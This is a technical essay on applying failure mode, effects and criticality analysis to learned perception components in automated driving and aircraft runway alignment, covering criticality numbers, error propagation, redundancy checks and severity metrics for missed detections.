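# How Machine-Learning Errors Are Traced Through a System and Rated for Criticality

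## How FMECA rates a component failure, and what a learned model changes

A failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) is a table that engineers fill in while they design a system. For each component, they list the ways it can fail, trace each failure to its effect on the whole system, and rate how much the failure matters. Engineers developed the method for hardware such as valves and resistors. They now also have to rate components that a computer has learned from examples, and the table's columns suit these components less well.

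Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind another car stopped in its lane. A neural network lists the vehicles in each camera image. It reports the stopped car in image after image, leaves it out of one, and reports it again a fraction of a second later. Downstream software has kept the car's last position, so the brakes stay on and the passengers notice nothing. An omission this short usually has no further effect. If the network had missed the car for a longer run of images, the two cars might have collided. The table row "network fails to report a vehicle" therefore covers both a harmless omission and a possible death, and someone has to rate that row.

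### The worksheet

In *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, Lundteigen and Rausand trace the method to a US military procedure of November 1949. Its best-known later form is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), usually cited as MIL-STD-1629A.

The analyst first divides the system into indenture levels, from the complete system through its assemblies to single parts. For each item at the chosen level, the analyst writes down the failure modes, meaning the observable ways it can fail, and checks them against a stock list: operating too early, failing to operate when required, operating intermittently, failing to stop, losing output, and giving degraded output. A network's failure to detect a car in one image fits "intermittent" or "degraded" fairly well, so the analyst can record it on the worksheet. However, the department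 excluded software from the standard's scope.

The analyst records three effects for each failure mode. The local effect is what happens at the item itself (the stopped car is missing from the list of objects). The next-higher effect is what happens in the assembly that contains the item, here the vehicle's running picture of the road. The end effect is what happens to the whole system. The analyst uses the end effect to choose a severity category, which must reflect the worst potential consequence.

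| Category | Name | Worst potential end effect |
|---|---|---|
| I | Catastrophic | Death, or loss of the whole system |
| II | Critical | Severe injury, or major damage that ends the mission |
| III | Marginal | Minor injury or damage, with delay or a degraded mission |
| IV | Minor | No injury or damage, only unplanned repair |

Analysts most often work upwards from the parts, whereas aviation's functional hazard assessment starts from what the aircraft must do and works down.

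Another column lists the compensating provisions, which are redundant items, monitors and alarms, backup modes, and anything an operator can do to limit the effect. Under the Department of Defense's procedure, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system. An item whose failure would bring the system down counts as a single failure point unless redundancy or an alternative procedure covers it. When analyzing the backup itself, the analyst must also assume that whatever made the backup necessary has already happened. For a broken safety device, the worksheet therefore has to show the catastrophe that follows when something exceeds the device's limit, even though the failure does no harm otherwise.

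### The criticality number

Severity alone would put a one-in-a-billion catastrophe above a weekly injury, so the second half of the method brings in probability. Where failure rates exist, the analyst computes a criticality number for each failure mode:

$$C_m = \beta \, \alpha \, \lambda_p \, t$$

Here $\lambda_p$ is the failure rate of the part, usually in failures per million hours. The failure mode ratio $\alpha$ is the fraction of those failures that occur in this mode. The mission phase lasts $t$ hours or operating cycles. The effect probability $\beta$ is the chance that the failure, if it occurs, leads to the end effect named in the row.

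Suppose a pressure sensor fails once per million hours, three in ten of its failures consist of reading too low, half of the low readings lead to the loss named in the row, and the mission lasts ten hours. Then

$$C_m = 0.5 \times 0.3 \times (1 \times 10^{-6}) \times 10 = 1.5 \times 10^{-6},$$

or 1.5 losses per million missions.

To rate the whole item, the analyst adds up the criticalities of its failure modes separately for each severity category. The standard's worked example has a part that fails 7.2 times per million hours, a one-hour phase and a $\beta$ of 0.5. Two of the part's modes are Category II, with $\alpha$ of 0.3 and 0.2. They contribute 1.08 and 0.72, so the item criticality $C_r$ for that category is 1.80 per million. The sum excludes a third mode, which accounts for half of the part's failures, because it is Category IV.

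The figure of 7.2 in the example is a base rate of 0.10 multiplied by 1.5 for the application, 40 for the environment and 1.2 for quality. Operating context therefore already has a large effect in a hardware analysis, but it has that effect by changing how often the part fails.

The results go into a criticality matrix, with severity on one axis and the criticality number on the other, or a probability grade from A to E where no failure rates exist. Entries farthest from the origin along the diagonal get attention first. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide to applying the standard, recommends plotting single failure modes instead of item totals, because a total can hide which mode is dangerous. The numbers are suitable only for ranking because they depend partly on judgment, most of all in the choice of $\beta$. The standard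 sets $\beta$ at 1 for an actual loss, between 0.10 and 1 for a probable loss, above 0 and up to 0.10 for a possible loss, and 0 for no effect.

Analysts have long read $\beta$ in two ways, as confidence in the effect they have written down and as the chance of losing the system. The Reliability Analysis Center's advice is close to the first reading. It treats $\beta$ as the share of occasions on which the failure mode produces the stated effect, and the analyst lists the other effects too, so that the shares add up to one. In its example, a train whose brakes lock skids to a halt nine times in ten and derails once in ten, depending on when and where the brakes lock.

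In a second example from the same guide, a resistor fails open. The analyst first assumes that the result is always catastrophic, so $\beta$ is 1 and the catastrophic entry is 0.375 per million hours. The analyst then decides that only one such failure in ten would be catastrophic and the rest minor, which lowers the entry to 0.0375. The tenfold drop comes entirely from the analyst's judgment about the effects of the failure, since the resistor still fails just as often.

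### What changes when the component is a learned model

Standards disagree on the meanings of "error" and "fault". Lundteigen and Rausand define a failure as an event, a fault as the state that follows it, and an error as a deviation from the correct value that may still lie within requirements. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software standard that defines an error as an erroneous state or a human mistake, and a fault as the way that error appears in the software. For a learned component, it is more useful to define a model error simply as a wrong output, whether or not anything broke or harm follows.

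When a learned model makes an error, usually nothing in it has broken. A resistor that fails open has changed physically and stays open until someone replaces it. The network that missed the stopped car did not change, and it would miss the car again if given the same image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a learned sign detector's behaviour as deterministic and systematic, but still models each missed image as a random failure with a constant probability. This assumption is fair if the images arrive at random, because the randomness then comes from the images. It fits a drive less well, because each image looks much like the one before and a cause of one miss is likely to cause the next. The worst case in the paper is a detector that gets a whole sequence wrong.

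Error rates are also measured per input, while safety targets are set per hour or per use. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares a target of no more than $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour for road vehicles with an error rate of about 0.01 per image for the best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The difference in units is not in itself an obstacle. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that failure mode analysis still applies to AI systems if engineers reinterpret exposure, which may mean miles, hours of a task or calls to a software tool. The 1980 formula also allows $t$ to count operating cycles, and an image can be treated as a kind of cycle.

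A camera that delivers 20 images a second delivers 72,000 an hour, so an error rate of one in a hundred gives 720 errors an hour. Labelling photographs is a different task from finding cars, so this calculation only indicates scale. To meet the road target, $\beta$ would have to be about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. No analyst can judge a probability that small, and the standard's lowest band above zero extends up to 0.10. The analyst must either find another way to determine $\beta$ or make the row describe a rarer event than a single wrong image.

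For the resistor with only one possible end effect, $\beta$ was 1. For the network, $\beta$ depends first on how long the error lasts. *The missing link* (2021) proposes linking a perception component to vehicle safety through "hazardous misperception patterns", the patterns of error that can lead to harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies its template to a car stopped ahead. The tracker, the software that follows objects from image to image, loses the car after nine consecutive misses. A physics calculation puts the crash five misses later, so at most thirteen misses in a row are survivable. (Engineers call such a margin, measured in time, the fault tolerant time interval.) If each miss independently had a one in ten chance, fourteen in a row would have a chance of one in $10^{14}$. If low sun caused all fourteen, the chance would be roughly that of meeting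 a stopped car in low sun, even with the same error rate per image.

A long miss does not always end in a collision, either. In the driving software examined in *ADPerf* (2025), the tracker treats an obstacle as gone after more than a second without a detection. When the obstacle is detected again, it has no recorded history, so the software predicts its path badly and replans repeatedly, and the car freezes. As with the train with locked brakes, the failure has a mild end effect and a severe one, and they belong in different rows.

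The effect of a failure also depends on the situation. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) applies the same probability of perception failure to different parts of a modelled journey. At high speed the failure reduces safety more in free driving than at an intersection, while at low speed the order reverses. A single $\beta$ for "missed object" would average over these differences and be inaccurate for both free driving and intersections.

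The effect of a perception error also depends on the rest of the system. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares low-compute and higher-compute perception on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded driving, using two published planners, which are programs that choose the car's path. With one planner, IDM, the change in detections altered the safety score in only 5 of 1,440 situations. The other, PDM-Closed, was more sensitive, and the higher-compute perception worsened its score in 44 per cent of the situations where the score changed. The events were sparse and this is one benchmark, but it is hard to see how anyone could assign $\beta$ to a detector without knowing which planner it will feed.

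### Burton's causal model and the chain from sensor to actuator

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) describes how the effect of a network's error depends on the rest of the system. Limits in the training data or the network's design leave the network with an insufficiency, meaning that it handles some kind of input badly. An actual input of that kind, called a triggering condition, causes the network to give a wrong output. A later processing step may catch or correct that output, for instance with a plausibility check or a second calculation from other data. Burton calls the result a safety-related failure only when that step compensates too little, so that the system can act unsafely.

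The requirement takes the form of a contract. For every input $i$ that meets a set of assumptions $A$ about the surroundings, the output of the learned system $M_S$, later processing included, must satisfy a set of guarantees $G$. The measured failure rate is the fraction of such inputs for which it does not:

$$\lambda_{M_S} = \frac{\#\{i : A(i) \wedge \neg G(i, M_S(i))\}}{\#\{i : A(i)\}}$$

This $\lambda$ is a proportion of inputs, whereas the 1980 formula uses an hourly rate. The guarantees can allow single mistakes. Burton's pedestrian example requires at least one correct detection, accurate enough to avoid a collision, in any sequence of $N$ images. Both $N$ and the true mix of situations on the road depend on the application. Burton thinks nobody can ever characterise that mix perfectly, so any measured rate is an approximation.

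Burton also includes a table for pedestrian detection that looks much like an FMECA worksheet, with error classes, causes and countermeasures. It lists comparison with other sensors as a countermeasure during operation for some missed detections, but lists no countermeasure during operation for misclassifications. The table has no column for severity or for $\beta$, so it shows where compensation might happen but not how often.

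One can put the missing term in. If later processing compensates for a share $d$ of the errors, and a share $h$ of those that get through lead to the end effect in the row, then

$$\beta = (1 - d)\,h.$$

A filter that removes 99 errors in 100 cuts $\beta$ by a factor of a hundred only if the errors it lets through are no more dangerous than the ones it removes. There is reason to doubt that they are. The errors that crash the car are consecutive ones, and Burton observes that these may be harder to detect than scattered errors, which later processing may filter out.

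In a vehicle, the steps form a chain from the sensor through the model, tracker and planner to the actuator. The trace below follows the stopped car through this chain, using the miss counts from the example above.

| Stage | What it does | One missed image | Fourteen missed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Records the scene | Image contains the car | Images contain the car |
| Model | Lists the objects in each image | Car absent once (local effect) | Car absent throughout (local effect) |
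| Tracker | Follows objects over time | Keeps the car's position | Drops the car after the ninth miss (next-higher effect) |
| Planner | Chooses path and speed | Braking continues | Computes a path through an occupied lane |
| Actuator | Brakes and steers | Car stops as planned | Brakes act too late or not at all (end effect: collision) |

Errors can enter at any stage. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, separate primary errors, which arise within a stage, from propagated errors, which are caused by bad input from the previous stage. If a detector misses a car in a clear image, the error is primary, but if it misses the car because the image was noisy, the error is propagated. The recorded data do not label errors as primary or propagated, so a statistical model is needed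 to separate them. In that model, an upstream error immediately raises the rate of downstream errors, and the effect then decays exponentially, on the argument that fresh data soon override old mistakes. This decay is an assumption that is reasonable for scattered errors but fits the stopped car less well, because each further miss makes matters worse.

The chain also changes how much a system depends on its backup. With hardware, a harmful double failure is rare partly because the first failure is rare. When a model errs hundreds of times an hour, nearly all the protection has to come from the backup, and there may be little left if fog blinds the second sensor along with the first. Severity is even harder to reduce than likelihood, because the severity category depends on the worst potential consequence, and a redundant sensor makes a collision less likely but no less severe. Driving more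 slowly in bad weather, one of the measures that Burton lists, could reduce both the likelihood and the severity of a collision.

Rating a learned component therefore requires answering two questions. The first is what determines $\beta$ and severity for a given model error, in a given situation and for a given duration. The second is when the trackers, second sensors, monitors and fallbacks around the model justify lowering either value.

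## A worksheet analysis of a runway-alignment neural network

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) includes a worksheet that traces a neural network's failures up to an unsafe landing. The paper analyses a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Engineers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova did the work for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which released it in July 2026. The work is research, and a notice at the front states that it does not constitute FAA policy.

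Engineers reserve DAL A, the most rigorous of aviation's development assurance levels, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The team's previous study had covered a function whose failure would have only minor consequences, so they wanted a harder case. They scored four candidates, two of them battery monitors, and gave far more weight to the complexity of the AI and to publishability than to safety criticality. They then assumed a DAL A rating to force a rigorous analysis. Because the rating is partly an assumption, the worksheet is more useful for how it connects a network's error to the rating than for the rating itself.

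### Three cameras, three networks and an autopilot

The system might serve as a backup when the pilots are incapacitated, as happened on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. One camera sits on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own runway perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter discards images that the network was not trained to handle. The network estimates the crosstrack position $d$ (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line) and the heading angle $\theta$ (the angle between the aircraft's long axis and that line) from each remaining image. The flight management system, the aircraft's navigation computer, combines the estimates from the three subsystems and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

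Paul and colleagues treat a failure as potentially catastrophic whether or not a human can override the autopilot, so having a pilot supervise does not lower the rating. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* makes the opposite choice for its runway-sign detector, and rates both a lost and a false alert as minor. The pilot using that detector is already looking for the signs and slowing down, and the detector adds a warning in case the pilot is distracted. In the GE system, the autopilot steers by the networks' estimates, and a pilot would have to notice a bad estimate and take over during the landing roll.

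The team took its small network from a public Stanford dataset, recorded in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator with a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan on runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. Software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, using a procedure from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020). Newer systems do much better. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports a median crosstrack error of 0.07 metres over 60 test runs for a system that also estimates its own uncertainty. A more serious limitation for a worksheet about three units is that all the Stanford images come from a camera on the right wing. Without images from the nose or the left wing, the team could not measure how often the three units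 would be wrong together.

### Two paths to a catastrophic rating

The GE team started with a top-level functional hazard assessment. The function is lateral steering, which can fail by stopping or by giving a wrong result that nobody detects. The team then added rows for the perception units and for the network inside each unit. The rows, read from the bottom up, form the same kind of chain as the local, next-higher and end effects in an FMECA.

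| Level | Wrong output | Missing output |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Robustness failure: the network gives wrong correction values | Out-of-distribution input: the filter removes the image and the network gives no output |
| Perception units combined | Hazardously misleading correction data | Loss of correction data from all units |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | Loss of lateral steering |
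| Rating | Catastrophic, DAL A | Catastrophic, DAL A |

In a robustness failure, noise or a slight distortion that was absent from the training data causes the network to give a wrong answer. Julian and colleagues tested how little distortion this takes. They first ran 400 ordinary simulations with a closely related network, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centre line. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would push the aircraft off the taxiway. The search found no failure with changes of up to 2.7 per cent of the brightness range. The aircraft left the taxiway after 26 images at 2.8 per cent, and after 11 at 4 per cent. An algorithm chose these disturbances to be the worst case, so the results are weak evidence of how often dirt or glare would have the same effect. But they show that a network can pass ordinary tests and still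 have this failure mode.

An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from the training images, for instance because the sensor has been replaced or recalibrated. If the filter works, it blocks the image before it reaches the network, so the system produces no output instead of a wrong one. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the vehicle can do without the data. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar level-by-level worksheet for an underwater robot that looks for its dock. It proposes that, if the camera data vanish briefly, the robot use acoustic guidance or keep the maximum safe distance while it is uncertain. An aircraft rolling along a runway cannot wait at a distance, so it immediately needs another source of steering.

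The filter therefore does not lower the severity ratings in the GE worksheet. It does replace plausible wrong data with missing data, which the flight management system can recognise more easily, but this helps only if something else can take over. The team mentions that the flight management system also receives other sensor information, but no row or requirement specifies what it would steer by if all three cameras became useless. Unlike a military FMECA, the GE worksheet has no column for compensating provisions.

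The step from the network level to the perception level also makes an unstated assumption. The network rows describe an error in one network, while the perception rows describe the loss of data from all the redundant units, or misleading data from the combined set. If only the right-wing network is wrong, the other two units still supply good values. For the error to reach the perception level, at least one other unit must fail too, or the flight management system must combine the values so badly that one wrong unit is enough. Paul and colleagues write that an error in the right-hand unit can lead to misleading data, but they do not work out under what conditions.

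An appendix nevertheless rates both network conditions as catastrophic and assigns them DAL A, so the network gets no architectural credit for the two other units. This is cautious and consistent with FMECA's worst-case rule for severity. An FMECA would account for the redundancy through $\beta$, which here is the probability that the other units fail to prevent harm once one network is wrong. The GE worksheet has no field for $\beta$, whose value depends mostly on whether the units fail independently.

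### Ten cycles of disagreement

A network cannot detect that its answer to a normal-looking image is wrong, because it has nothing to compare the answer with. Paul and colleagues therefore place the check further along the processing chain, requiring the flight management system to announce a failure of position determination when the correction values from all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. The wait presumably keeps scattered errors from each triggering an alarm. They present the three units as a simple notional example, so it would be unfair to judge the requirement as a finished design, but working through it shows how much a real requirement would have to specify.

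The length of a cycle is one such matter. Julian and colleagues used one image per second and a taxi speed of 5 metres per second. If a cycle is one image, ten cycles take 10 seconds and the aircraft travels 50 metres. An aircraft that has just landed moves much faster. Suppose it rolls at 30 metres per second with an uncorrected heading error of 2 degrees. In 10 seconds it drifts

$$30 \times 10 \times \sin 2^\circ \approx 10.5 \text{ metres}$$

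to the side, which in the simulations of this runway means that it has left the runway. At 20 images per second, ten cycles take half a second and the drift is about half a metre. The same requirement could be harmless or useless, depending on a number that it does not contain. In the fastest failure that Julian and colleagues found, an alarm after ten images would have come one image before the aircraft left the taxiway.

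"Disagree" also needs a threshold, because three estimates of a distance will almost never match exactly. Someone must then decide what happens if two units agree and the third does not. On the natural reading, this raises no alarm because the three values do not all disagree, and a majority vote would follow the pair even if the pair is wrong. A single cycle of accidental agreement would also restart the count.

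The most dangerous case is when all three units are wrong in the same way. Their values then agree, no alarm sounds, and the flight management system steers towards the wrong line. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested a similar case on the same simulated runway and aircraft. They trained five versions of a taxiing network from different random starting weights and flagged any image on which the five disagreed by more than a threshold. At some positions the networks agreed on a wrong answer, and the aircraft left the runway without a flag. Near the middle of the range, the networks often disagreed although the aircraft was safe. The results also changed considerably with the threshold.

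Those five networks all used the same camera, whereas the GE system has three cameras in different places, which should help. In an earlier paper, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) found that a camera on the right wing gave a better view of the runway when the aircraft was left of the centre line, and that the aircraft went off the runway from more starting positions on the right. A left-wing camera would presumably have the opposite weakness, so the two units would tend to disagree when a poor view was the problem.

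Different viewpoints offer less protection against a misleading object in every camera's view. In the same study, the network treated a marking at the side of the runway as the centre line and steered the aircraft off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied normally from the same position. Three networks with the same training might all follow that marking.

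After a correct alarm, a supervising pilot can take over. In the version without a human, the requirement does not specify who receives the announcement or what happens next. The flight management system can no longer rely on its correction data, which puts the aircraft in the row for lost data, also rated catastrophic. Like the input filter, the alarm turns an undetected error into a known loss of data, and the rating could come down only if a fallback made that loss survivable.

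### Errors at night

The GE team publishes test results for five versions of the network. The version they analyse was trained on images taken in all conditions. The other four were each trained on images from only one condition: morning, afternoon, overcast or night. The table gives the loss, a measure of average squared error, so lower is better.

| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
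|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all conditions has a far lower loss at night than the networks trained without night data, and a lower loss than the one trained only on night data. Its loss at night is still four to six times its loss by day. The team describes only one network and does not ask for a different one in each unit. If all three units run copies of it, all three get worse at night together, so darkness is a possible common cause of failure. The losses do not show whether the three would err in the same direction, which would not trigger the alarm, or in different directions, which would.

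The worksheet has no clear row for these night errors. The training set contains 45,118 night images, so a night image is not out of distribution and the filter should let it through. The robustness row does not fit either, because it covers disturbances missing from the training data. A night error is an ordinary wrong answer to an input that the designers expected, which is the most common kind of model error. Paul and colleagues discuss this kind of error at length. They call it acceptable behaviour for a learned model, since no such model is always right, and they decide to count it as a failure condition whenever it can contribute to a failure higher up in the system. Yet they list only the robustness and out-of-distribution conditions in the network rows.

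The loss cannot fill that gap, because it does not measure danger. It combines errors in distance and angle into one average, so nobody can convert it into metres from the centre line or use it to tell a few large errors from many small ones. Chakraborty and Bansal also found that darkness can prevent some failures and cause others. From one position about 110 metres along the runway, the aircraft failed in the morning but stayed on the runway at night, because darkness hid the misleading marking. From another position at 190 metres, it was safe in the morning but failed at night, because the centre line was too dim. Chakraborty and colleagues later found more generally that some large estimation errors did no harm because the aircraft recovered further along, while some small ones led it off the runway.

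The effect of a perception error depends partly on the controller that turns estimates into steering. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares taxiing controllers under the worst perception errors within a given range. One kept the aircraft on the runway. Another reacted so strongly to crosstrack error that, when it misjudged the aircraft's position, it over-corrected and steered the aircraft off the runway. A third gave too much weight to heading and let the aircraft drift off the side. The GE worksheet includes an autopilot but no steering law, so its rows can't distinguish between these cases.

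### What the list of failure conditions has to carry

Comparing the worksheet's rows with the requirements is an easy way to find omissions. The listed system requirement is that each unit compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centre line. The design also needs the crosstrack position, but no listed requirement covers it, and none limits the error in either value. Other work on this task starts with the aircraft's behaviour. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) requires that the aircraft never leave the runway and that the controller guide it towards the centre. Boeing required its own experimental taxiing system to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. With such a limit, an analyst could at least work out how large an estimation error the steering can tolerate.

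To address the robustness failure, the GE team required the training data to exercise all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the network's output. They considered the quality of this requirement outside the scope of the study. The requirement is limited to known variations, and developers can't deliberately train the network for disturbances they haven't thought of.

The team builds a larger safety argument on the worksheet, using the Overarching Properties. The FAA and NASA are considering these three general properties as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards do not fit. Intent means that the specified behaviour correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders want. Correctness means that the finished product does what the specification requires under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part the specification does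 not require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network because nobody can reliably name the requirement that a group of neurons serves, as an engineer can for a piece of conventional code. Paul and colleagues therefore look for harmful behaviour instead of unnecessary parts. If the safety assessment identifies every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and requirements on the component or on the systems after it mitigate each one, then no part of the component can cause such an effect. The rule about ten cycles of disagreement exists so that the argument can include protection outside the network. Other engineers verify separately that the flight management system meets the rule.

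The innocuity argument holds only if the list of failure conditions is complete. Paul and colleagues say that theirs is not exhaustive, and that for systems of this kind it is hard to prove that any list is. An unlisted failure condition is more serious here than in an ordinary worksheet, where it is only a missing row, because it leaves the argument's conclusion unsupported.

Tests of Boeing's system suggest what a list might leave out. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports about 4,000 simulated runs with varied weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft reached the centre line and stayed near it in only 55 per cent of the runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent. One cause was dim early-morning light, which an analyst might have guessed. Another was a crossing about 1,450 metres along,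 where a second runway interrupted the painted lines. On clear afternoons the network also went wrong because the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

They then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run met the requirement, so the steering controller was not at fault. After they retrained the network on a broader set of images, the share of runs that left the runway fell to 0.6 per cent in the best version. That version still could not handle the crossing, and the researchers had to add images of that stretch to the training data. A general requirement for varied data had removed the shadow problem but not the crossing problem, which they found by simulating the whole aircraft and looking at where it failed.

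None of these results supplies the frequencies that the GE worksheet lacks. To find failures, Fremont and colleagues started the aircraft anywhere up to 8 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course, but real landings are not spread evenly over that range. Paul and colleagues leave open how to give a learned model a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor. Qi and colleagues sketched a probability model that links the levels of their underwater worksheet, but they chose its numbers only for illustration. They also concede that the links depend on the words experts choose for each deviation, so two teams could trace the same network error along different paths.

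## Recorded driving scenes and the severity of a missed object

To rate a row such as "network fails to report a vehicle", an analyst must know where the vehicle was, how fast both cars were moving and who else was on the road. Researchers can get much of this information from public collections of recorded drives, in which annotators have marked the positions of the road users around the car. They run a detector on the recording, compare its output with the annotations, and calculate what the car would have had to do as a result of each error.

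### The braking that a missed object demands

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by the hardest braking that the car would have needed to avoid hitting it. Suppose a car drives at speed $v_{ego}$ towards an object a distance $R$ ahead, which moves in the same direction at $v_{obj}$. The closing speed is $\Delta v = v_{ego} - v_{obj}$. During the reaction time $t_{react}$, before the brakes respond, the gap shrinks by $\Delta v\,t_{react}$. Braking at a constant deceleration $a$ then uses up another $\Delta v^2/2a$ before the speeds match. The car just avoids a collision if these two distances add up to $R$, which gives

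$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t_{react})}.$$

Kaul and colleagues set the reaction time from sensor to brakes at 0.3 seconds and cap the resulting deceleration at 10 m/s², about the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. The table applies the formula to a car travelling at 50 km/h whose detector misses a stopped car for one second.

| | Stopped car 80 m ahead | Stopped car 20 m ahead |
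|---|---|---|
| Required deceleration without the miss | 1.3 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² |
| Gap after the missed second | 66.1 m | 6.1 m |
| Gap when the brakes respond | 61.9 m | 1.9 m |
| Required deceleration after the miss | 1.6 m/s² | 49.6 m/s² |

When the stopped car is 80 metres ahead, the approaching car stops gently with or without the miss. At 20 metres, it needs an emergency stop even without the miss, and after the miss it needs almost five times the braking any car can produce. Even braking at 10 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 45 km/h.

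Relative speed matters as much as distance. If the car 20 metres ahead is moving at 30 km/h, the closing speed is only 20 km/h, and the demand after the missed second is 1.2 m/s², less than for the stopped car at 80 metres. The demand rises again if the car ahead is braking. With $a_{obj}$ as that car's acceleration (negative when it brakes), the equations that Kaul and colleagues solve numerically can be rearranged to

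$$a = \frac{(\Delta v - a_{obj}\,t_{react})^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t_{react} + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{obj}\,t_{react}^2)} - a_{obj}.$$

$R$ is the distance to the centre of the object, so the actual gap to an ordinary car is at least two metres shorter. This difference hardly matters at 80 metres, but at 20 metres it would eliminate the remaining margin.

The harm also depends on who is hit. Gamerdinger, Teufel and Volk belong to a group at the University of Tübingen that has published two metrics for perception safety. In the newer one, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, estimate a pedestrian's chance of death from the vehicle's speed $V$ in km/h and the pedestrian's age $A$:

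$$P_{death} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,8.0941 - 0.0012V^2 - 0.0525A}}$$

At 45 km/h, this formula gives a chance of death of about 3 per cent for a 40-year-old pedestrian and 15 per cent for a 75-year-old. A companion formula gives the chance of serious injury as 69 and 86 per cent. Neither collision falls in the top band of the EPSM severity scale, which covers collisions in which death is more likely than not. An analyst who followed the FMECA rule of rating by the worst potential consequence would put both in Category I.

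The braking formula assumes the object is in the car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore also calculate the sideways acceleration needed to pass the object with half a metre to spare. In one recorded drive, a detector missed the car in front for 38 images. The braking demand reached the cap of 10 m/s², but a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², a gentle lane change, would have been enough. The calculation does not account for whether the next lane was free.

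When a false detection makes a car brake for nothing, the main danger may come from behind, because the following driver does not expect it. Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking demand by how long the phantom object persists, and call the result the false speed reduction. Their formula has no term for a following vehicle, so a phantom stop on an empty road scores the same as one in front of a lorry. EPSM has a term for the vehicle behind, but the term measures how important it is to detect that vehicle.

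### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers already rate failures by situation under ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. Analysts pair each malfunction with an operational situation, such as driving on a motorway, and rate the pair on three scales. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, severity runs from S0 to S3 and exposure to the situation from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means a driver could hardly avoid the harm.

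A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, the strictest. Each step down in any one class lowers the result by one level, through C, B and A to QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. Exposure and controllability cover much of what $\beta$ covers in FMECA, because they describe how often a failure coincides with a dangerous situation and how often someone prevents the harm.

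*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's definition of controllability, which refers to "the timely reactions of the driver". Because a driverless car cannot rely on such reactions, the paper proposes rating the vehicle's own fallback instead, by the probability that it reaches a safe stop within the fault tolerant time interval. The rating would have to reflect the scene, because a car designed to pull over cannot do so when the shoulder is blocked.

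In a car with a driver, controllability can lower a rating considerably. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It also gives the example of a simpler system, a lane-keeping assistant. No driver can hold the car against an extreme steering command, so preventing one requires an ASIL D safeguard, which can be a simple limit on steering force. The driver can probably correct any error within that limit, so the rest of the function is usually rated QM. This low rating depends on both the limiter and the driver, and a car that does not rely on a driver lacks the second protection.

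A second difficulty in applying ISO 26262 to learned models is its definition of a hazard. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) note in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, but a model can make an error without malfunctioning. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a perception module rated QM that fails to identify objects under certain conditions, creating a hazard without any hardware fault.

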